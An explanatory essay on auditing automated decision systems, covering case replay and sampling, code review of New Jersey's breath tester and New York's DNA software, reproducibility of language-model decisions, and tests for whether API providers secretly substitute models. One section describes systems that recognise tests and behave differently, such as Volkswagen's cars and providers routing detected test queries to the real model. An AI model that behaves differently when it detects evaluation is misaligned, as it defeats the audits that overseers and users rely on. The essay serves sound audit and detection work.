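A replay can show that someone intervened without showing who or why. Gothenburg, Sweden, also promised to measure distance along walking or cycling routes, and about 12,000 pupils took part in its 2020 school placement round, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020). The round went badly, and the city commissioned an outside review. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that the reviewers found improper influence by parents, managers and politicians. If that influence changed any placements, a replay would list them as unexplained mismatches, and investigators would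 need interviews and emails to explain them.

### How many cases to replay

Running 12,000 cases takes very little computing, so an auditor with usable records should replay all of them. Sampling is for caseloads where each case takes human work, such as typing in a paper file.

If a share p of all cases are departures, the chance that n random cases contain none is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest departure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the usual 95 percent level. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

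p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 clean cases, the departure rate could still be 1 percent. In a caseload of 200,000, that is 2,000 people.

Rarer faults will usually escape. If a fault affects 0.15 percent of cases, a sample of 300 misses it with probability

0.9985^300 ≈ 0.64.

For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9985 ≈ 2,000 cases.

When the sample contains departures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One departure in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a departure rate of up to 1.6 percent.

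These formulas treat departures as if they were scattered at random, but software faults mostly cluster in one branch of the rule. Suppose a benefit has a special calculation for foster carers, who make up 300 of the 200,000 recipients, or 0.15 percent. A random sample of 2,000 would include about three of them. If the auditor instead draws 20 cases directly from the 300, even a fault that affects only one foster carer in five will show up with a probability of

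1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99.

An auditor who can't replay everything should therefore sample each branch separately, and add cases that fall exactly on a threshold.

The results then need weighting. If 4 of the 20 foster carers' cases are departures, and none of 300 other cases are, the overall rate isn't 4 / 320, or 1.25 percent. The best estimate is

0.0015 × 0.20 + 0.9985 × 0 = 0.0003,

or 0.03 percent. For foster carers the rate is 20 percent, and that is the number they will care about.

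### What reading the code adds

The auditor can list the announced branches from the rule, but the code may contain branches that nobody announced. For example, a line might exempt one taxpayer's number from inspection. In a register of a million people, an auditor would have to re-run the decisions for 950,000 randomly chosen people to have a 95 percent chance of including that taxpayer. A reviewer could find the line in an afternoon by searching the code for names, identity numbers, postal codes and dates. Conditions that depend on the time or on which employee is logged in also deserve attention, as do disabled safety checks.

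But reviewers miss mistakes, even of a kind they know to look for. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that endangered most internet users. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it passed an open review and went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it, because its structure was slightly unusual.

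Problems in code are even harder to find when a programmer has deliberately hidden them. Programmers compete in an annual contest to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes. Kroll and colleagues also cite unauthorised code that remained in Juniper's security products for years despite considerable expert review. A clean code review is therefore decent evidence against carelessness, but weaker evidence against fraud.

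It is also mathematically impossible to build a checker that can read any program and always determine whether it will ever favour the mayor's cousin. For any computation P that awards no school places, consider a program that runs P and then, if P finishes, gives the cousin a place. This program favours the cousin exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that for every P. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

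The theorem matters less to auditors than it may seem to, because it only rules out a method that works on every program, and a reviewer has to deal with just one. Most eligibility rules carry out a fixed number of steps and stop, so whether they finish is rarely in doubt. Thousands of lines of badly organised code are a more common obstacle.

### New Jersey's breath tester

Police in most New Jersey counties once used the Alcotest 7110 to estimate drivers' blood alcohol from their breath. Twenty drivers challenged the device, leading to the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The court asked a retired judge to assess the device, and he heard four months of testimony. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to release the source code, so he had to rely on black-box tests in which the device measured samples of known alcohol content. He concluded that the device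 was reliable.

Draeger then joined *State v. Chun*, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for a review of the code. The court gave an independent software house 90 days from receiving the code to report its findings.

The Alcotest measured each breath in two ways, with infrared light and with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. Two breaths gave four readings. If the readings agreed closely enough, the device reported the lowest, truncated to two decimal places. Otherwise the person had to give a third breath. The legal limit was 0.08 percent.

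Three breaths produced six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the program corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest of the six, the device reported the next lowest. Suppose a driver's three breaths gave infrared and fuel-cell readings of 0.110 and 0.111, then 0.081 and 0.079, then 0.082 and 0.083. Only the last two breaths agree with each other, so the correct result is 0.079, which the device should report as 0.07. The faulty program would use 0.081 and report 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

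An ordinary test with a stable sample would rarely trigger this fault, because two measurements of the same sample nearly always agree. Draeger's expert found the fault by reading the code.

A second problem was in the specification. New Jersey had long required two readings to be within 0.01 of each other. In an earlier case, a trial court misstated that limit, doubling it. The scientist who had set the device's limits knew that the court's arithmetic was wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the device to use the wider range, partly to reduce the number of third breaths. Third breaths almost disappeared. The change also hid the memory fault, which could arise only with a third breath.

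The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the wider range and in effect ordered a replay of every pending case. For a report with two breaths, let m be the mean of the four readings. All four had to lie between

min(0.95m, m − 0.005) and max(1.05m, m + 0.005).

In one of the court's examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, so m is 0.086 and the limits are 0.081 and 0.091. The reading of 0.080 is too low, so prosecutors can't use the report to prove that the driver was over the limit. Under the doubled range of 0.076 to 0.096, the device would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08.

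For reports with three breaths, the state had to recalculate the result with a corrected formula. It could do so only because the printed reports listed each reading as well as the final number.

Neither of the independent experts who examined the code noticed that it could raise the fuel-cell result by up to a quarter of its difference from the infrared one. This adjustment compensates for aging fuel cells, which react more slowly and start to read low. It became known when a Draeger programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The drivers argued that the two measurements were therefore not independent, although Draeger had advertised that they were, and that the code might contain other hidden adjustments.

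The court accepted that the adjustment undercut Draeger's marketing but found it scientifically sound. It pointed to the black-box tests and to many records in which the fuel-cell reading was higher than the infrared one, which would be odd if the program were always raising the fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one. These are good reasons to trust the device's accuracy. The court's statement that it was confident the code's errors "have been revealed" seems less well supported, given what the reviewers had overlooked.

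A defence expert had counted thousands of programming errors. The court treated nearly all of them as matters of style and concluded that, of the four main features in dispute, only the memory fault could produce a wrong report. A long list of defects is weak evidence of departures from the announced rules until someone shows which defects can change an outcome.

The judgment covered one model, and drivers later challenged its replacement, the Alcotest 9510. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2025) had another judge hold hearings on the newer device. The court has since dismissed that litigation and let the stayed prosecutions resume, according to the New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order*.

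### New York's DNA software

In New York City, code review uncovered an unannounced rule, and a replay then measured its effects. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. The program analysed samples containing DNA from two or three people and calculated a likelihood ratio for each suspect. This is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same results if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect.

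OCME refused for years to let defence experts see the code. A federal judge ordered its release to one defence team in 2016, and the team's experts found a function that sometimes discarded evidence. The program was supposed to combine results from 15 locations in the genome. At each location, it added up how common the observed variants were in each of four reference populations. If any total reached 97 percent, it left that location out without alerting the user.

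This departed from the method OCME had described in sworn testimony and published articles. OCME had made the change in 2011, shortly after the program went into use, without telling the state commission that had approved the program. An OCME official later swore that the modification "did not affect the methodology".

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues tested that statement in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They ran the program with and without the function on the 439 mixed samples from OCME's validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of them, or 24 percent.

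Matthews and colleagues then compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, making 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, the function changed the result so that it pointed to an innocent person. They conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion.

Their own table only partly supports that conclusion. Five comparisons also moved the other way, so there were 23 false inclusions with the function and 23 without it. OCME also described the strength of each result in words, such as "limited" or "strong" support. Of the 116 comparisons in which this description changed, 73 moved towards exclusion, which is the correct direction for people who had contributed nothing. But the function strengthened six existing false inclusions and weakened only two.

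*Examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* describes a later experiment, run on a near clone of the program, that also found effects in both directions. On average, dropping a location favoured the suspect when the location showed six variants and counted against the suspect when it showed five.

The direction doesn't matter for a regularity audit. The program departed from its published method in about a quarter of the samples, and nobody outside OCME could have known. The fault was common enough that ten samples picked at random would have included an affected one 93 percent of the time. But even a mixture made in a laboratory has no correct likelihood ratio, so a strange number would not have revealed the function. An expert who programmed the published method might have noticed the mismatch, although important settings in programs of this kind are often hidden in the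 source code.

The number of defendants affected is still unknown. Validation samples aren't real cases, and the original 2011 version was never released, so Matthews and colleagues had to imitate it by switching the function off.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification proves, without sampling, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A programmer writes the specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program must do, and a proof that the code satisfies it. A second program checks every step of the proof. For a benefit that goes to people earning up to 1,000 a month, the proof would cover every possible income, including exactly 1,000. Kroll and colleagues say that, where feasible, this is the most helpful thing a programmer can do for later testing.

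The proof shows only that the code agrees with the specification. Robodebt's programmers could have proved that their software averaged annual income correctly, and the averaging would still have been unlawful. An incomplete specification is as dangerous as a wrong one, because a program that pays nobody satisfies the requirement "never pay anyone who earns more than 1,000". The auditor therefore has to compare the specification with the announced rule, line by line. This is still easier than checking the code against the rule, because a specification is often much shorter and leaves out the code's technical details.

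A proof also can't show whether the inputs were outdated or whether a clerk changed the result afterwards. It covers the software part of F but not the staff steps.

Formal verification used to take too much work for nearly all public systems. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A language model can now write much of such a proof, which reduces the work. People don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof, but a person still has to read the statement being proved.

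Verification can show, for example, that a program never writes data outside the memory reserved for it. Such a proof might have prevented the Alcotest's memory fault, but it would not have caught the doubled tolerance, because the device did what the state had asked for. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification, which for a benefit or a visa means deciding what the law requires.

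### Decisions made by language models

If an office uses a language model to read and decide applications, a replay may fail to reproduce a decision even when nothing improper happened. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. The pick is partly random when a setting called temperature is above zero. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

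Identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

A model performs billions of such operations. The server may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the answer if "approve" and "refuse" are almost tied. The risk is greater when the model writes out its reasoning first, because one different word near the beginning can change everything after it. An applicant's result may then depend on how busy the server was, which is unlikely to be part of any announced rule.

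The records for a language model therefore have to include more than the application and the answer.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A supplier may change the model behind a familiar name, or withdraw it |
| The full prompt, including the office's standing instructions | One changed sentence in the instructions amounts to a change of rule |
| Documents and search results the model read, in order | The same search may return other pages next month |
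| Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | They control the random picks |
| Software, hardware and how the server grouped requests | They affect rounding |
| The complete answer, with token probabilities if available | They show how close the decision was |
| The code that turned the answer into a decision | It may misread "not ineligible" as a refusal |

An office that rents a model from another company may be unable to record the server details or keep a copy of the model. It should find this out before it makes decisions that someone may later have to check.

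Where an exact replay is impossible, the auditor can run each case repeatedly. Suppose the record shows a refusal, and 100 reruns give 97 approvals and 3 refusals. The system may have produced the recorded refusal, but if so, the applicant lost a benefit through a 3 percent chance. Unless the announced rule includes a lottery, the system has failed the requirement to treat identical cases alike, whether the correct decision was approval or refusal.

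Reruns can also reveal changes that nobody recorded. The auditor runs 1,000 past cases twice and counts how often the two reruns disagree. If the system hasn't changed, the original records should disagree with the first rerun about as often. If the reruns disagree in 40 cases but the records disagree with the first rerun in 90, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The office may have changed the model or the prompt since the decisions were made, or staff may have overridden some of the answers.

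A model that gives perfectly repeatable answers can still misapply the announced rule, so the auditor also needs to compare its answers with the rule in cases where the rule has a definite answer. The check is much easier if the office uses the model only to extract facts, such as the monthly income on a payslip, and leaves the decision to ordinary code. The auditor can then replay the code exactly and check the extracted income against the payslip.

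## Testing a system from the outside

Replays and code reviews need the operator's records. An auditor without them can still run black-box tests, using invented inputs or inputs from ordinary users. These tests are easiest on systems anyone can use, such as a video site or a paid language model. They are much harder on a tax office's system, because filing an invented tax return is usually a crime.

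### Designing the test

The simplest test is to send the same input repeatedly. Suppose a tester asks an insurer's website for a quote 50 times with identical details and gets two different prices. The website's pricing may include a random element, the insurer may have changed its rule between requests, or the software may use something the tester didn't hold constant, such as the browser or the time of day. The tester can separate these explanations by holding one more factor constant at a time.

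A second design changes one factor that the operator has promised to ignore. If an insurer promises to ignore surnames, the tester can send 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the surname, in random order. Suppose the two prices differ in 22 pairs. That is weak evidence if identical requests get different prices just as often, so the tester needs the first test as a baseline. The direction of the differences is more informative. If the differences were noise, each surname would get the higher price in about half of the 22 pairs. A split of 18 to 4 or more uneven would happen by chance about once in 230 times.

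The tester can also change a factor that is supposed to matter. If a benefit goes to people earning up to 1,000 a month, the tester enters 1,000 and then 1,001 in the agency's online calculator. If the threshold is unpublished, the tester can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Eleven tries are enough to locate it among 2,048 (2^11) possible values. This assumes there is only one threshold, and the search will probably miss a special case elsewhere.

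Many systems respond to a person's history as well as the current request, so testers create accounts and give each one a different history. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 bots to watch TikTok videos and learn what the app would recommend to them, according to *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators. Bots let the tester control everything the account does, but they may not behave much like people.

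Real users can donate their data instead, for example by installing a browser extension that records what a website shows them. Their data are realistic, but volunteers differ from other users and from one another in many ways. Kroll and colleagues therefore consider observing a program on its natural inputs a weaker method than choosing the inputs. A randomised trial combines the advantages of both methods because real people use the system, but each sends a randomly assigned version of the input.

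### A placebo button on YouTube

YouTube tells viewers they can manage their recommendations with feedback tools such as "Dislike" and "Not interested". In *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether these tools have any effect. Volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

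In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals. In the fifth, the placebo group, the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button. The placebo group was necessary because recommendations change anyway, and people who have just rejected a video may start watching different things.

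Between December 2021 and June 2022, the researchers collected usable data from 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. They called a later recommendation "bad" if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated the similarity of the rest, about 163 million pairs. If b₀ is the rate of bad recommendations in the placebo group and b₁ is the rate in a group with a working button, the share that the button prevented is

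1 − b₁ / b₀.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla also surveyed users, many of whom felt the controls changed nothing, and concluded that they were right. The trial doesn't quite support this, since a button prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations. However, a viewer who still sees the other 57 percent could easily fail to notice the difference.

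It is harder to say whether YouTube broke a promise. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. On its face, "Don't recommend channel" promises only to stop recommendations from one channel. If a viewer then gets a similar video from a different channel, YouTube has kept that promise, but Mozilla's measure counts the recommendation as bad. Mozilla's researchers acknowledged that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. A procedural regularity audit would instead have counted later recommendations from the blocked channel, and even one would have broken the announced rule. The trial is good evidence of the buttons' effect, but YouTube never announced how large that effect should be.

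### Facebook's political advertising policy

Facebook's policy on political advertising was more specific. In about 60 countries, it required advertisers to confirm their identity, declare any ad about social issues, elections or politics, and name who paid for it. Facebook also promised to look for undeclared political ads and take them down. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) checked how well it did so.

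The researchers used the Ad Library, Facebook's public website listing the ads it is running. From July 2020 to February 2021, they tried to make a daily copy of the active ads of every page known to have run a political ad. They checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had acted on it. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Advertisers had correctly declared most of the political ads, so the researchers judged Facebook's own enforcement by what happened to the rest.

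| Undeclared ads | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook marked the ad as political | 32,487 | 40,191 |
| Facebook did not mark it | 116,963 | Unknown |

On these figures, Facebook caught

32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) ≈ 22 percent

of the undeclared political ads, and only 45 percent of the ads it marked were political.

The two percentages come from different kinds of evidence. The researchers counted missed ads only from clearly political advertisers, such as parties and candidates, because Facebook's policy required these advertisers to declare every ad. They could therefore treat each undeclared ad from these pages as a definite violation without judging its content. The count is probably too low because it leaves out undeclared political ads from other pages.

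Deciding whether Facebook had wrongly marked an ad did require judgement. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had marked in the United States. They agreed that 65 were political and 166 were not, but couldn't settle the other 69, mostly because it was unclear whether an ad about a social issue was trying to influence public opinion. The figure of 45 percent counts all 69 disputed ads as political. It would be 22 percent if none of them were, and it is 28 percent among the 231 ads the researchers agreed on. The researchers also applied the American error rate to the whole world, although reviewers may make different mistakes in other languages.

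Facebook's enforcement was also inconsistent. Among clearly political pages, the rate of missed ads was up to 53 times higher in some countries than in the United States. Some advertisers also kept running undeclared political ads in the United States during Facebook's temporary ban on all political ads there after the 2020 election.

Le Pochat and colleagues worked without Facebook's help but relied on its data. They couldn't confirm that the Ad Library was complete, and a second Facebook source showed that they had missed about a million political ads. They also couldn't see ads that Facebook rejected before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million American submissions from advertisers who hadn't completed the identity checks. The audit therefore covers only violations that got past the first review, and Facebook's overall record may be much better than 22 percent.

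### Whether a service runs the model it names

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, which lets a customer's program send text and receive an answer. The customer pays for a named model but sees only the text that comes back, so a dishonest provider can send some requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. If a public office has announced that a particular model assesses its applications, the substitution breaks the announced rule even though the office doesn't know about it.

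To check whether a provider is running the model it claims to, a tester has to compare a collection of the provider's answers with a collection from the real model. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because the same model can answer the same question in many ways. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, because a provider can dictate the answer with hidden instructions, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

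Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this for models whose weights (the numbers that define the model) are public. The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects, say, ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service, with the same settings. The tester then measures how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If W₁ is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, W₂ the average between two answers from the service, and B the average between one answer from each, the distance is

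D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B.

A one-word example shows how this works. Asked for a colour, the real model answers "red" 70 percent of the time and "blue" 30 percent. The service answers "red" 40 percent of the time and "blue" 60 percent. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so

W₁ = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

W₂ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52,

B = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46,

and D = 0.58 + 0.52 − 0.92 = 0.18. If the service ran the real model, all three averages would be 0.58 and D would be zero.

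Even when two models are identical, D is rarely zero in a finite sample. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and calculates D again. If only about ten of 1,000 such shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the probability of identical models producing a D that large is about 1 percent.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 250 answers each from the original and altered models, it detected the typical alteration 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and a common 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version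 of Llama 3 differed from the original model's as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the services from Together AI passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company.

A provider may fail an equality test because it swapped the model, quantised it (stored the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run), or got a setting wrong. Whether quantisation or a wrong setting counts as a departure depends on what the provider promised, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

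### Resellers and their price lists

Later researchers turned to closed models, whose weights are secret, and to the companies that resell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and picks the known model whose answers are closest.

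The fingerprint matched a model other than the one named in 11 of 24 cases. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time, so 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false flag on average. Some of the mismatches look like ways to save money, such as using a small open model in place of GPT-4o-mini. But two of the 11 matched larger versions of the named model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute a larger model, so the program may have confused closely related models.

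A matching fingerprint did not guarantee the expected performance either. The program identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three services, but the model scored only about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions there, compared with 84 percent at Google's official service. Accuracy is also a poor test of identity. The small model that seemed to be standing in for GPT-4o-mini scored 43 percent on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 45 percent. The difference was clearer on a harder mathematics test, where the small model scored 3 percent and the real one scored 14 percent.

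Lin and colleagues tested ten gateways, which sell many companies' models through one account. They trained a program to recognise each model from features of its answers to 55 questions, such as the number of reasoning steps. It recognised 97 percent of the answers from the official GPT-5 service. At one gateway it recognised 97 percent as well, but at another only 13 percent. If the second gateway sent a share q of requests to other models, and the program never mistook those models for GPT-5, then

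0.97 × (1 − q) = 0.13,

so q is about 87 percent. The true share could be lower, because unusual settings or hidden instructions might also make the real GPT-5 harder to recognise.

The same researchers also checked the bills, where the announced rule was much clearer because a gateway's price list and its own token count determine what each request should cost. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly the right amount. One charged 7.6 percent too much, and another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, which is 62.8 percent too much.

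### Honest providers that look dishonest

A provider that substitutes only a tenth of its answers is much harder to catch. In the colour example, if the service used the real model for 90 percent of requests and the substitute for 10 percent, it would answer "red" 67 percent of the time. The distance D would then be

2 × (0.70 − 0.67)² = 0.0018,

a hundredth of its former size. D depends on the square of the difference, so cutting the substituted share to a tenth reduces the signal a hundredfold.

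Honest providers also differ from one another in the temperatures they choose, how strongly they discourage repetition and what instructions they add, usually without documenting any of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the distance could be quite large even between copies of the same model at reputable providers. A tester who compares every provider with one standard configuration will therefore accuse some honest ones, but may miss the cheats by allowing for all these differences.

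Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, offered a partial solution. Instead of comparing whole collections, they looked for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The tester runs a copy of the named model over each answer and calculates how surprising every token is. If s is a token's surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise that the model expects at that point, and v is the variance, the answer's score is

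z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv,

where the sums run over all the tokens. Answers from the named model should score near zero and rarely above 3. A provider's choice of temperature shifts all its answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the whole batch centres on zero. Answers from another model tend to stand out even then. The tester counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with the most that honest configurations normally produce, which was between five and eight in 200 answers.

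The researchers tried the method on 26 services they classed as honest, and none had a false alarm rate above 7 percent. With 200 requests and 10 percent of the answers substituted, the method caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When they adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same honest differences, it caught none of the 10 percent substitutions they tried.

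The new method still misses some substitutions and flags some honest services. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. When it audited a service that openly adds its own instructions, it flagged the service in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the same danger of falsely accusing honest providers, and compares the tools a model calls rather than the text it writes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) sensibly requires all such tests to flag a different model but not an honest change of temperature.

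API-TAIL also requires a copy of the named model, so it can't be used on closed models, for which the only reference is the developer's own service. A tester can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, or the developer's answers today with its answers last month, but can't show that the developer ever ran the model it named.

### Systems that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the system treats the tester like anyone else, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Their software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

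The laboratory test was easy to recognise because it followed a fixed, published procedure. Tests of online services can be just as easy to recognise if they use new accounts, odd questions or the same prompt hundreds of times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot such queries and send them to the real model. Suppose a provider substitutes 10 percent of ordinary answers but recognises nine out of ten test requests. Only 1 percent of the tester's answers, or about two in 200, will then be substitutes, too few for any method described here to detect reliably.

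Testers should use realistic inputs and avoid announcing the test. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the shadow services during their audit because doing so might have changed how the services behaved. Mei and colleagues took many of their prompts from real chatbot conversations and asked each question only once. Testers should also spread requests over time and use new ones in each audit, since any test they publish becomes easy to recognise.

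The strongest check compares test results with what happened to real users. An auditor might submit 500 test applications to a lender and find no departures from the announced rules, then examine 500 real customers' applications and find 15. If departures were equally likely in both sets, the chance that all 15 would fall among the real ones is about one in 36,000. But the real applications may have been more complicated. To rule this out, the auditor can copy the details of the real applications into new test applications and see whether the departures recur. If they disappear, the lender's system is probably recognising the tests, or staff are treating real customers differently.

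An outsider can get such records from volunteers who donate their decision letters or let a browser extension record what they see. Mozilla's trial had this protection because its participants were ordinary viewers using their own browsers.

### How much black-box evidence is worth

Kroll and colleagues rank black-box tests as the least powerful method because their coverage is limited and they rarely reveal a cause. They cite a study in which changing a web user's stated gender changed the job advertisements the user saw. Its researchers couldn't tell what caused the difference or whether it would appear beyond their own data.

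The argument about coverage is correct, but it applies mainly to systems that pass. If the tester invented the inputs, even a thousand successful tests don't give an error rate for real cases. But if a gateway publishes a price and charges 62.8 percent more, a tester can tell without seeing its code that it broke its announced rule.

A procedural regularity audit can often show that a system broke its announced rule without showing why. If an advertising company has promised that gender plays no part in which ads people see, a repeatable effect of gender breaks the promise, whatever caused it. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. For example, Australia's consumer regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. An outsider could have noticed that the top hotel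 often wasn't the cheapest, but would have had to guess why.

Defenders of black-box testing also point out that it is often the only method available. The British regulators heard that academics and non-profit groups in particular lack access to systems, partly because operators are reluctant to cooperate. Auditors who test from the outside may still face legal penalties for copying data from a website. Le Pochat and colleagues acknowledged that Facebook's terms might prohibit what they did, but argued that the public interest justified it.

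A better argument for outside tests is that they require less trust in the operator. Kroll and colleagues note that anyone able to edit a log can make it show events that never happened. An operator can also hand over code that it doesn't use. A tester who sends the requests and saves the answers has evidence that the operator can't rewrite. The test also covers the whole system, including settings and staff steps that a code review might miss. The Facebook study shows that outside tests lose their advantage on trust when the tester has to rely on data the operator publishes.

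The two methods work best in sequence. An outsider who finds that identical applications get different answers on Mondays and Fridays can't explain why, but can tell a regulator or court which deployment logs to demand.

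## Building systems that can prove which rule they applied

Deployment logs and archived code are only as trustworthy as the office that kept them. An operator could avoid this problem by publishing its program, inputs and results. Edward Felten, who wrote *Accountable Algorithms* with Kroll and colleagues, pointed out in a blog post that checking is then trivial if the program makes no random choices, because anyone can run it and compare the results. But a decision about a person usually depends on private information, such as income or illness, and the operator may have good reasons to keep part of the rule secret too. Designers can instead build a system that produces evidence of each decision as it is made, which outsiders can check without seeing the secrets.

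### The dispute over transparency

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair. One obstacle to publishing it is that some formulas stop working once people know them. A lender can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the risk from stand-ins such as credit history. Applicants who knew the formula could improve the stand-ins without becoming any more likely to repay, which would make the score a worse predictor of repayment.

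Even when an operator can publish everything, readers may learn little from the code. If the designers didn't plan for review, reading and testing the program may not establish whether it has a given property. The code of a machine learning system shows how the program learns, but not the rule it has learned. If the system learns from every query, any published version is immediately out of date. If the program makes random choices, outsiders who have the code, the inputs and the results still can't rule out that somebody fixed the outcome.

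Other scholars put more weight on disclosure. Kroll and colleagues cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that "transparency of scoring systems is essential". The New York DNA software strongly supports their view, because its hidden function was discovered only after a judge ordered the release of the code. If the medical examiner's office had instead locked in the altered program in 2011 and proved that every later result came from it, all the proofs would have been valid, but the function would have stayed hidden.

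Defenders of disclosure can also question the argument that it invites gaming. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that people are less likely to game features that are hard to change or very close to what the operator wants to know. So a formula that applicants can easily game may be a poor one, and keeping it secret prevents criticism as well as gaming.

Kroll and colleagues accept that transparency often helps and offer their methods for use alongside it, which narrows the disagreement. The income limit for a public benefit is law, so the agency has no reason to hide it, and only the applicants' data need protection. Fraud scores and commercial formulas are harder cases. A court or regulator can read the rule in private, while the public checks that the operator applied that same rule to everybody.

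### Commitments

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope that the operator leaves in public view. Nobody can see inside it, and the operator can't swap the contents. One common way to make a commitment to a file m is to pick a long random number r, the opening key, and publish

c = H(m, r),

where H is a fingerprint function like the ones auditors use to compare programs. To open the commitment, the operator reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c. Finding a different file and key that give the same c is impractical, so the commitment binds the operator to the original file.

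The random key hides the contents. If an agency published a fingerprint of each outcome without a key, anyone could compute the fingerprints of the only two possible outcomes, "approve" and "refuse", and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit key, they would also have to guess the key, which has about 10^77 possible values.

An operator should publish the commitment to its rule before anyone applies. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The commitment can be as short as 64 characters, however long the program is.

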